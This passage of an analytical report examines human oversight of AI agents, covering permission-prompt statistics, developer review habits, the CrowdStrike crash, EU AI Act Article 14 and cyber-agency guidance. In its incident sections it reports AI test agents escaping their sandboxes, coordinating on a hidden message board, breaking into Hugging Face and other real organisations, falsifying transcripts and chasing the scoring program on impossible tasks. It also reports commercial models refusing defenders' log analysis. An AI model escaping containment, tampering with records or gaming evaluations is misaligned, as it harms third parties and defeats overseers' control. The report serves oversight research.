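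Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same puzzles without human direction. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place, for about $96. They conclude that the human teams often did worse because their instructions to the assistant were poor. But a wrong answer in the competition only wasted time, because teams learned at once whether the hidden text they submitted was correct. Alerts and patches can seldom be checked this way, so the result doesn't show that people are unnecessary for handling them.

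### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to the company's logs. Most requests are harmless, so even careful reviewers would approve most of them. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent, and someone who never read anything would approve 100 per cent. The approval rate by itself therefore can't show that many people click without reading, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. The company's experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence of inattention.

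Users, however, reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A plan covers many steps, comes before the work starts, and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. Plans may also contain more to disagree with, and users may reject one because they dislike the design, without having noticed any danger. Still, the figure shows that people do object when they have a real choice to make. They might catch more security problems if developers moved some decisions into the plan, such as which servers and accounts the agent may access.

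Many users change their settings to avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Some of these rules allow any command. Many others allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write a program to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks. An organisation that relies on approval before action may therefore have much less of it than its policy calls for, and would have to inspect the settings to find out.

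Auto mode suspends these very broad rules while it runs so that the commands still go through the automated check. Narrower rules still apply.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm that agents did under manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and on how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

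The comparison is not randomised. Auto mode became the default only in August, so people outside Anthropic had mostly chosen to use it. Those people may have been more skilled, or may have used it for safer work and kept manual approval for risky changes to live systems. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because people may leave an agent in auto mode alone for longer, which gives it more chances to do damage.

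The shares also cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode's share could be lower even if it prevented no serious harm. Suppose that manual and auto mode each had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be exactly 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. This could happen if, for instance, attempts that auto mode blocked also led to flags. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, or how many there were in total, so readers can't rule this out.

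The finding fits the testers' results, and the gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic examined. This is reasonable evidence that auto mode was no worse than manual approval as people actually practised it, but weak evidence that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half.

### From approving to interrupting

People change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions behind them. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and next stopping.

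Anthropic plausibly interprets this as users moving from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works, but few of the interruptions seem to have been about safety. A model sorted 500,000 of them by reason. The most common was that the user wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, where agents need more correction. People who have bad experiences with an agent probably stop using it before their 750th session, so those who remain aren't typical.

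Live supervision also depends on how long people have to keep watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch closely for that long, and the longest turns probably include some of the most ambitious work.

Anthropic could see only single actions in products that other companies build on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, which include searching for unknown security flaws. These figures are upper limits, because the classifying model sometimes labelled actions as involving a human when they did not. Human involvement thus seems lowest on tasks where mistakes are probably hardest to notice. Less than 1 per cent of all actions appeared to be irreversible, so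 a later check could still have led to a correction for most of them.

The agent also started some of the oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions take little of a person's time, but they help only when the agent recognises that something is unclear, and an agent fooled by an intruder's disguise has no reason to ask.

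### What developers say they check

Logs record what people clicked but not why. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They found that much of the oversight happened before the agent did anything. Developers wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, worked out a plan with it, and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test. After the agent finished, they reviewed the result.

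The developers rarely watched the agent work. They gave their agents small tasks that were soon finished, and they had found that an agent that goes wrong is hard to steer back. This may explain the apparent conflict with Anthropic's account of experienced users who supervise actively. One developer said that he had to stop the agent, rewrite his request and start again. When an agent is this hard to correct, the stop control may be the only part of live supervision that works well.

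Reviewing the result took a lot of effort, and each time the agent corrected a mistake, developers felt they had to read all the code again. One said he approved every single line. Others used shortcuts:

- They checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They ran the tests and took a pass as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
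- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know well, and trusted it more if a second agent agreed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary, since nobody can read everything. In security work, however, each can miss a problem. A user who studies a plan carefully can still miss an instruction an attacker has hidden in a file, because it takes effect only later, when the agent reads the file. Tests usually check that a program does what it should, so a patch can pass them all and still leave a login page open to intruders. Two agents may agree because they make the same mistake.

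All 17 developers were frequent users who had few worries about the cost of computing, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews are more than a year old, and agents now take on longer tasks. The interviews show that these habits exist among skilled people, but not how common they are or how many flaws get through as a result.

### Known cases in live work

An experiment would probably have missed several of these findings. Participants in a test of permission prompts have to use the settings they are given, so the test would not have revealed that half the users had written rules to avoid the prompts. A flaw-finding contest would not have shown that reports would pile up with maintainers. However, experiments can measure how many attacks people miss, and random assignment can show what caused a difference between two groups.

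An organisation can combine the two by putting known cases into real work. A centre like the university's could add simulated attacks to its queue and choose at random whether analysts see the AI system's verdict. If a wrong verdict raised the miss rate as much as it did in Bono's trial, about 40 simulated attacks in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. At five a day, the test would take 16 days. Analysts would keep doing their normal work and wouldn't know which alerts were simulated.

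Anthropic could have introduced auto mode for a random half of its users first and compared the two halves. Because serious harm is rare, the comparison would need many sessions, roughly 47,000 per group if such harm occurred in one session in 1,000 and auto mode halved the rate. Anthropic could easily study that many, since one chart in its autonomy study used 500,000. It would have to grade a random sample of sessions from each group, not only the flagged ones.

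Planted test cases need some care in live systems. A simulated alert needs a label that the response software can read but the analyst can't see, so that nobody disconnects a working server because of it. A company that plants a bad patch to test whether reviewers notice it would have to block the patch from release, whatever the reviewers decide.

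## What incident reports show about failed oversight

Incident reports describe unplanned failures, which can include kinds that nobody thought to test with planted cases, though the company responsible usually writes the reports. Several recent reports give enough detail to work out who or what was watching a system, how long a person took to notice the harm, and what stopped it.

### An update sent to every customer at once

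CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. Between new versions of Falcon, the company sends out small files that describe suspicious behaviour to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed customers' Windows computers. The file held configuration data and was separate from Falcon's AI models, so no AI system caused the crash. The case is still relevant to oversight because CrowdStrike had relied on a program to decide whether the file was safe to send.

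CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file that referred to 21 inputs when Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to read it. The new file required a particular value, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing input. The checking program approved the file because it was written as if Falcon supplied all 21.

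According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released the file partly because it trusted the checking program and partly because four earlier releases had worked. Taddeo and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of clean record.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers that had already crashed by hand. About 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online ten days later. Customers could choose to stay on an older version of Falcon, but they had no such control over files like this one.

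### Releasing in stages

CrowdStrike has since adopted staged release. The company first sends an update to a small group of computers, then waits and checks for crashes, slow machines or a jump in false alarms. If it finds no problems, it sends the update to a larger group. Otherwise, it withdraws the update before anyone else receives it.

Suppose a supplier protects a million computers. It sends an update to 10,000 of them immediately, to 100,000 more after two hours, and to the remaining 890,000 two hours later. If the update crashes every computer that receives it and the supplier reacts as fast as CrowdStrike did, 10,000 computers crash instead of a million.

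This form of oversight adds delay but almost no computation, because each computer loads the same file once, only later. In the example, most customers wait four hours for a new defence. Many intruders move faster than that, so a supplier might reasonably shorten the waits for an urgent update.

Staged release catches only faults that appear during the wait between groups. A fault that affects one computer in 10,000 has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a first group of 10,000 computers, and a backdoor that needs a trigger would probably pass through every group unnoticed.

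A security operations centre could introduce a new version of its triage agent in the same way. For example, a centre with 10,000 daily alerts might give the new version 100 of them. If that version wrongly closed 5 per cent of the alerts it received, it would make five mistakes on the first day instead of 500. However, wrongly closed alerts are harder to notice than crashed computers, so staff would have to review all 100 alerts, which would take a little over eight hours.

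### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In a test called ExploitGym, each agent had to show it could exploit a flaw in a target program. The agents worked in environments meant to be sealed off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI says agents reached the internet from 8 July through weaknesses in a shared internal service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

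OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, far too many for people to supervise one by one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices together with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had set up an improvised message board on the shared service, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack.

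Besides the network restrictions, OpenAI had a security tool that watched its infrastructure for unusual activity. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but used them mainly on internal coding agents and much less on research tests like this one.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a language model that sorts the company's security signals helped to raise the alarm. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The disclosure doesn't say how long the first alarm went unanswered, but the change suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

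Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work, because the logs contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Staff switched to an open model on their own machines. A security team planning to use AI to analyse attack logs should probably check beforehand that its model will accept them.

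The last recorded action in the intrusion came on the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face's security staff had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Many of the agents' runs had also ended the day before, for reasons that METR could not determine. OpenAI did not stop the attack because it did not know the attack was happening. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, asking whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI found the connection to its own agents only on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

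### The warnings before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's own report.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
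| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was scanning the internal network and using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the shared service | They rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses they knew of; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on the same service | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
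| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | They told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

The monitoring worked on 27 June, when the tool raised an alert and responders traced it to the right test and saw how the agents were communicating. The on-call staff then made the wrong decision, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so they probably trigger most alerts by doing roughly what they were told to do.

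The information also did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or realise how important it was, although other staff had seen one in May and June. If they had known, they might have kept the tests switched off. Instead, responders fixed particular weaknesses, and the agents found others within days.

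Stopping the agents also took time. They gained further access to OpenAI's own systems during the five and a half hours on 19 July. The company believed it had shut down every version of the research model by 23 July, but found one more running and shut it down on 29 July. Staff need a reliable list of what is running to be sure they have stopped everything. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt tests by type of task or agent.

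### Reading 70,000 messages

A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files would need about 194 hours to read them all, or roughly 24 eight-hour shifts. The agents wrote them over about five days, so two readers on duty around the clock could have kept up on average. But ten seconds is optimistic, because many messages were long strings of abbreviations that made sense only to someone who knew the earlier ones. The reading would take almost 1,170 hours at a minute each.

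A monitor could have read them far more cheaply. The judge that Felicia and colleagues tested would cost about $21 for 70,000 checks, though a capable judge that also read the context would cost more. But somebody who knew about the board would first have had to decide that it needed watching before a monitor or a person could read it.

Reconstructing events afterwards was much more expensive. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, some of them for experiments. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents".

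METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, though the two statements may refer to different records. An audit after the fact depends on at least one record that the agent cannot change.

### OpenAI's new rules for alerts

OpenAI is extending the monitors that read models' reasoning and aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. It wants staff to learn of worrying activity within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts now page someone at any hour. If on-call staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

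The important change is that a test should now stop by default unless somebody can show that the alert is false. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule suits research tests because OpenAI can restart them later and loses mainly time. A bank that paused its payment system under the same rule would lose much more from each false alarm.

Under these rules, an hour could pass between an alert and a pause. That would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one compromised machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. An hour would be too long for the fastest intrusions CrowdStrike has described.

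OpenAI says that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company improved its detection after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the monitor raises. A page would also have achieved little if the person on call had reached the same conclusion as in June.

### Internet access that nobody knew about

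OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models were doing hacking exercises in an environment run by Irregular, an outside company, and their instructions said they had no internet access. But a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

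The earliest of these runs dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact had not noticed either. No person stopped any of the attacks. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but another carried on after recognising this. In a third case, a model published a harmful package to a public registry. The registry's security software removed the package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

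Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Until then, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally used automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them, and a 10 per cent sample about a 47 per cent chance.

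In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so better containment would not have solved the problem. When a task needs the internet, someone has to define which systems the agent may access, and a monitor has to detect when it accesses others.

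Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after these incidents, and briefly paused its own. It also paused riskier training environments for several weeks, and some of them were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August. It added a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It asks its partners to do the following:

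- check before every test that the environment is closed;
- have the model try to break out under close human supervision before the real test begins;
- state in the instructions what the model may and may not do, instead of describing the environment;
- confirm that the task can be solved.

The last of these would also have been useful at OpenAI. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for another way. Finding impossible tasks before a test begins takes work, but it may prevent many alerts later.

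### Mistakes of attention and mistakes of configuration

In both the CrowdStrike crash and the case of Anthropic's open internet connection, people had set something up wrongly, and nobody had the job of checking their belief that it was right. More careful reviewers would not have prevented the crash or closed the connection. An extra analyst reading alerts would not have helped either, because there were no alerts.

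Automated checks can often catch mistakes like these. Before each run, a short program can try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and block the run if it connects. CrowdStrike now checks automatically that the number of inputs matches. Once written, such checks use hardly any computation and no reviewer's time, but they find only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. OpenAI's environment had weaknesses that nobody knew about, so a simple connection test would probably have found nothing wrong.

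People at OpenAI also had several chances to intervene. On 27 June, they investigated the alert but misjudged what it meant. A rule about when to stop could have corrected that decision, though extra staff might not have.

Anthropic reports that automated monitors flagged some of its training environments as faulty, for instance because a model could cheat in them. Human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. By the spring of 2026, faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic froze changes for about a month, and over 10 per cent of the environments turned out to have problems. It is now making flags harder to dismiss, which will help only if reviewers also have time to investigate them.

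### Why incident reports give no failure rates

Incident reports don't give a reliable count of failures or of the occasions on which one could have happened, so they are a poor basis for calculating a failure rate. They cover only failures that somebody found, and Anthropic's failures went unnoticed for months until another company's disclosure prompted a search. Companies may also not publish some incidents.

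Incident reports also usually omit how many times overseers had to make a judgement. OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts its on-call staff handled before 27 June, or how many they judged correctly, so readers can't tell whether staff made one such mistake in ten alerts or one in a thousand.

Even when a report gives both the number of incidents and the number of runs, the resulting rate may not measure how often oversight fails. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate depends on how many environments had an open connection, and it doesn't show how often a reviewer would miss an attack. The UK institute's 10 runs in 122 come to 8 per cent, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 4 to 15 per cent. The 8 per cent is how often one model overstepped its limits in one kind of test with its safeguards reduced, not how often oversight failed. It should not be applied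 to a triage agent in ordinary use.

The cause of an incident can also remain in dispute. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not remove the main reason for the attack.

METR's independent investigation did not cover the earlier warnings or OpenAI's response to them, so the account of who knew what in May and June comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove confidential material, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note in the text. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation, including a check of whether the planned remedies address the causes, could take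 weeks or months.

Companies could measure failure rates by running drills. OpenAI plans to use automated probes to test regularly whether its controls work. If it staged 100 harmless escape attempts without warning the people on call, and counted how many did not lead to a pause within an hour, it would know the failure rate for at least those kinds of escape.

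## What laws and official guidance require

OpenAI chose its own deadlines for answering alerts, but governments have also begun to tell organisations how to supervise AI systems, through binding laws and advice from national cyber agencies. These texts are evidence of what authorities think people can and should do, but not of whether people can do it, because requiring reviewers to notice mistakes doesn't make them better at noticing them.

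### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. It sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use, which includes giving them a suitable interface. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the customer to put in place, or both. Under Article 26, the customer (the "deployer") must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

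The provider must enable those people to do five things. The right-hand column shows what each might mean for an agent that closes security alerts.

| Ability | Example in alert triage |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | Know how many attacks the agent tends to miss, and notice if it suddenly closes far more alerts than usual |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a fluent explanation makes a wrong verdict easier to accept |
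| Interpret the output correctly | Know that the explanation may not be the real basis for the verdict |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Reopen a closed alert |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the agent without losing the alerts it was working on |

A safe state is harder to define for systems that respond to attacks automatically. If stopping the system lifts every block it has imposed, the intruder gets back in, but leaving the blocks in place keeps some customers locked out.

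Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve a system's actions in advance. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so live supervision could be enough for some systems. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

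### Security AI that the Act does not cover

Article 14 probably doesn't apply to most security AI. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. But recital 55, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read the Act, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text.

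In the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, cameras, radar and drone control systems that directly protect a site's perimeter are high-risk, but an AI system that monitors an electricity grid's network traffic and warns security staff of intrusions is not. The Act may therefore require human oversight of an AI system that detects intruders at the perimeter, but not of one that detects intrusions in the network.

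The network monitor in that example only alerts people and works separately from the computers that run the grid. An automatic response system that can disconnect a pump to stop an attack is a harder case, because a mistake could interrupt the water supply. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, lists six safety functions that make a system high-risk. One is controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function, which might cover a security agent that can control a safety shutdown.

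The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The provider's intended purpose for the system must now include a safety function, and software that only automates work or improves efficiency does not qualify. However, the amended definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so it remains uncertain whether the pump example qualifies.

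Connected devices may be another exception. According to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*, the Commission treats AI-based security components of internet-connected devices as high-risk, although the narrower definition may have changed this. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

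The Act also exempts AI systems to the extent that people use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies to any type of organisation, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, so it can cover a private contractor. If an army and a hospital buy the same product, the exemption covers only the army's use. National security is hard to separate from public security, however, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars. Taddeo and colleagues wanted defence and national security bodies to meet their requirements for control in full, but the Act exempts these bodies when they use AI exclusively for defence or national security.

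The European Commission explains that research and development before a product's release is also exempt. Article 14 therefore probably would not have applied to OpenAI's July 2026 test of an unreleased model, even if the article had already taken effect.

### Dates and standards

Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A 2026 amendment postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union justified the amendment partly by delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

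Standards matter because Article 14 is so general. A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that it meets the matching requirement of the Act. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* based on the 2024 text of the Act.

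Companies can meet a formal requirement without achieving its purpose. For example, under IEEE 1012, an existing standard for checking software, a checker is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem objects that two companies can meet all three conditions while using the same language model, which would make them likely to overlook the same flaws.

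### What the cyber agencies advise

National cyber agencies have published non-binding advice that covers security AI more directly. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The American agency CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* covers AI in the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. It has German and Dutch co-authors, and NSA (2025) announced it on 3 December.

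| | AI agents | AI in industrial control |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a person's approval | High-impact actions and those that are hard to undo, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records | Critical operations, and most direct control of equipment by AI |
| Keep a record of | Instructions, tool use, reasoning, decisions, actions and changes to the agent's privileges | Inputs and outputs with their times, under an identity that distinguishes the AI from people and other machines |
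| Must be able to return to | An earlier version of the agent that behaved well | Conventional automation or manual control |

The six agencies recommend all three forms of oversight for agents: approval for some decisions, live monitoring with a way to interrupt, and audits with the ability to reverse what the agent did. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The agencies accept agreement among several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Agreement may add little if the agents all use the same model.

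In one of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs security updates has permission to write anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs that would have revealed an attack. The agencies advise holding every request to delete logs until a person approves it, and running agents where they cannot write to the logs. These measures would help against the tampering that METR found after the attack on Hugging Face.

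The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that logs can be enormous and repetitive. If a reviewer in the hypothetical security operations centre spent ten seconds on each of the 200,000 steps its agent takes in a day, reviewing one day's steps would take more than 550 hours. The agencies therefore recommend automated analysis alongside human review, and monitors that can pause an agent when it behaves unusually.

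They also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A strict reading would rule out much of the security work that companies already delegate, since alerts often contain confidential data and wrongly closing one can have serious consequences. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took a more favourable view of agents in cyber defence. It encouraged defenders to start with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy as confidence grows, with approval for high-impact actions and a way to halt the agent. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) announced similar guidance in June, advising government bodies to match the level of oversight to the use.

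For industrial control, the agencies distinguish between AI that makes recommendations and AI that controls equipment directly. Recommendations can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes. When AI controls equipment, a problem can escalate before an operator notices, so the agencies want a person brought in automatically when, for example, a reading is outside safe limits or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading. They say that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions.

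They also want operators to keep their manual skills and to learn to check the AI's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. For example, an operator can feel whether a generator is vibrating without relying on the AI's data. A security analyst has fewer such checks, but can phone an employee to ask about a strange login.

### Workload, response time and effectiveness

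Article 14 sets no limit on how many cases a reviewer may handle, no deadline for a response and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The six agencies' guidance on agents has no such figures either. It comes closest to measuring effectiveness when it recommends regularly testing whether an agent can get round its safeguards, including human approval. Those tests can show that an agent avoids asking for permission, but not necessarily how often a person approves something dangerous.

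The industrial guidance covers workload in more detail. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators, and they tell plant owners to compare the expected number of false positives with the base rate of real events. But in their worked example, a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures sets no figure for false alarms and asks only that they be "rare", although it requires warnings 30 days ahead, 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs.

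In the hypothetical centre, a false-positive rate of 3 per cent overloads a single reviewer. That reviewer might still understand the system, know about automation bias and have a stop button. If Article 14 applied, the provider could plausibly argue that it had enabled all five abilities, even though the reviewer's queue grew every day.

Critics object that the law assumes an attentive and capable reviewer. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Article 14 relies on human oversight without evidence that it works. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports the concern that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't always see how a model reached its result.

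The experiments on reviewers support the critics. The analysts in Bono's study knew some "harmless" verdicts were wrong, yet nearly half accepted a wrong one, so making people aware of automation bias may not protect them from it. A stop button also relies on human judgment. OpenAI's staff could have halted the test on 27 June but decided they didn't have to.

Defenders of Article 14 can point out that it requires people to be able to oversee a system "effectively", and a court could decide that a reviewer with more cases than they can handle cannot do so. Deployers must also give reviewers "necessary support", which could include enough colleagues and time. A single figure for workload would make little sense in an article that covers AI systems used for both job applications and the water supply, and a fixed response time could become outdated as attacks get faster.

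This is a good argument against writing one number into the law, but it doesn't explain why the law has no explicit duty to measure. Lawmakers could let each organisation choose its own target and still require it to test its reviewers with planted cases and keep the results. Ghanem proposes one measure that would suit such a duty, the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = P_esc / (P_emit × P_miss)

For a triage agent and its human reviewers, P_emit is the share of attacks that the agent wrongly closes, and P_miss is the share that reviewers miss when attacks are planted without regard to the agent's mistakes. P_esc is the share of attacks that get past both. Suppose the agent closes 10 per cent of attacks and reviewers miss 20 per cent of planted ones. If their errors were unrelated, 2 per cent of attacks would get past both. If 5 per cent actually do, the ratio of the actual share to the expected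 share, ρ, is 2.5, so reviewers are two and a half times as likely to miss an attack that the agent missed as they are to miss a planted one. A ratio well above 1 means that reviewers catch fewer of the agent's mistakes than the planted attacks suggest, perhaps because they see the agent's verdict first.

### Setting autonomy for each type of action

Some practitioners have turned the general advice into procedures for security teams. One checklist for security leaders divides an agent's actions into five classes: reading data, making changes that the agent can undo, sending messages outside the team, spending money, and deleting things that staff can recover only from a backup, if at all. Leaders choose an autonomy level for each class in each workflow, on a scale much like Ghanem's. An agent might search mailboxes on its own but need approval for every email it deletes. A team can also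 redesign an action to justify more autonomy, for example by having the agent disable an unused firewall rule instead of deleting it.

Unlike the official texts, the checklist tells leaders to budget the hours that staff will spend on approvals and reviews when they set the levels. It also tells them to name a substitute for each approver and have someone recheck a sample of approvals. An agent's permission to act without approval expires on a set date. If the accountable person does not renew it, the agent must again get approval before acting.

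The classes are only a starting point, since disabling an office worker's account and disabling a payment system's account fall into the same one.

The checklist also suggests reconsidering an agent's autonomy after a set number of corrections, such as two in a quarter. A centre with 10,000 alerts a day would probably pass that number within days if its reviewers looked carefully, so it would need a threshold based on the share of reviewed cases that were corrected. A team that never reviewed closed alerts would record no corrections, and its agent would appear to deserve more autonomy.
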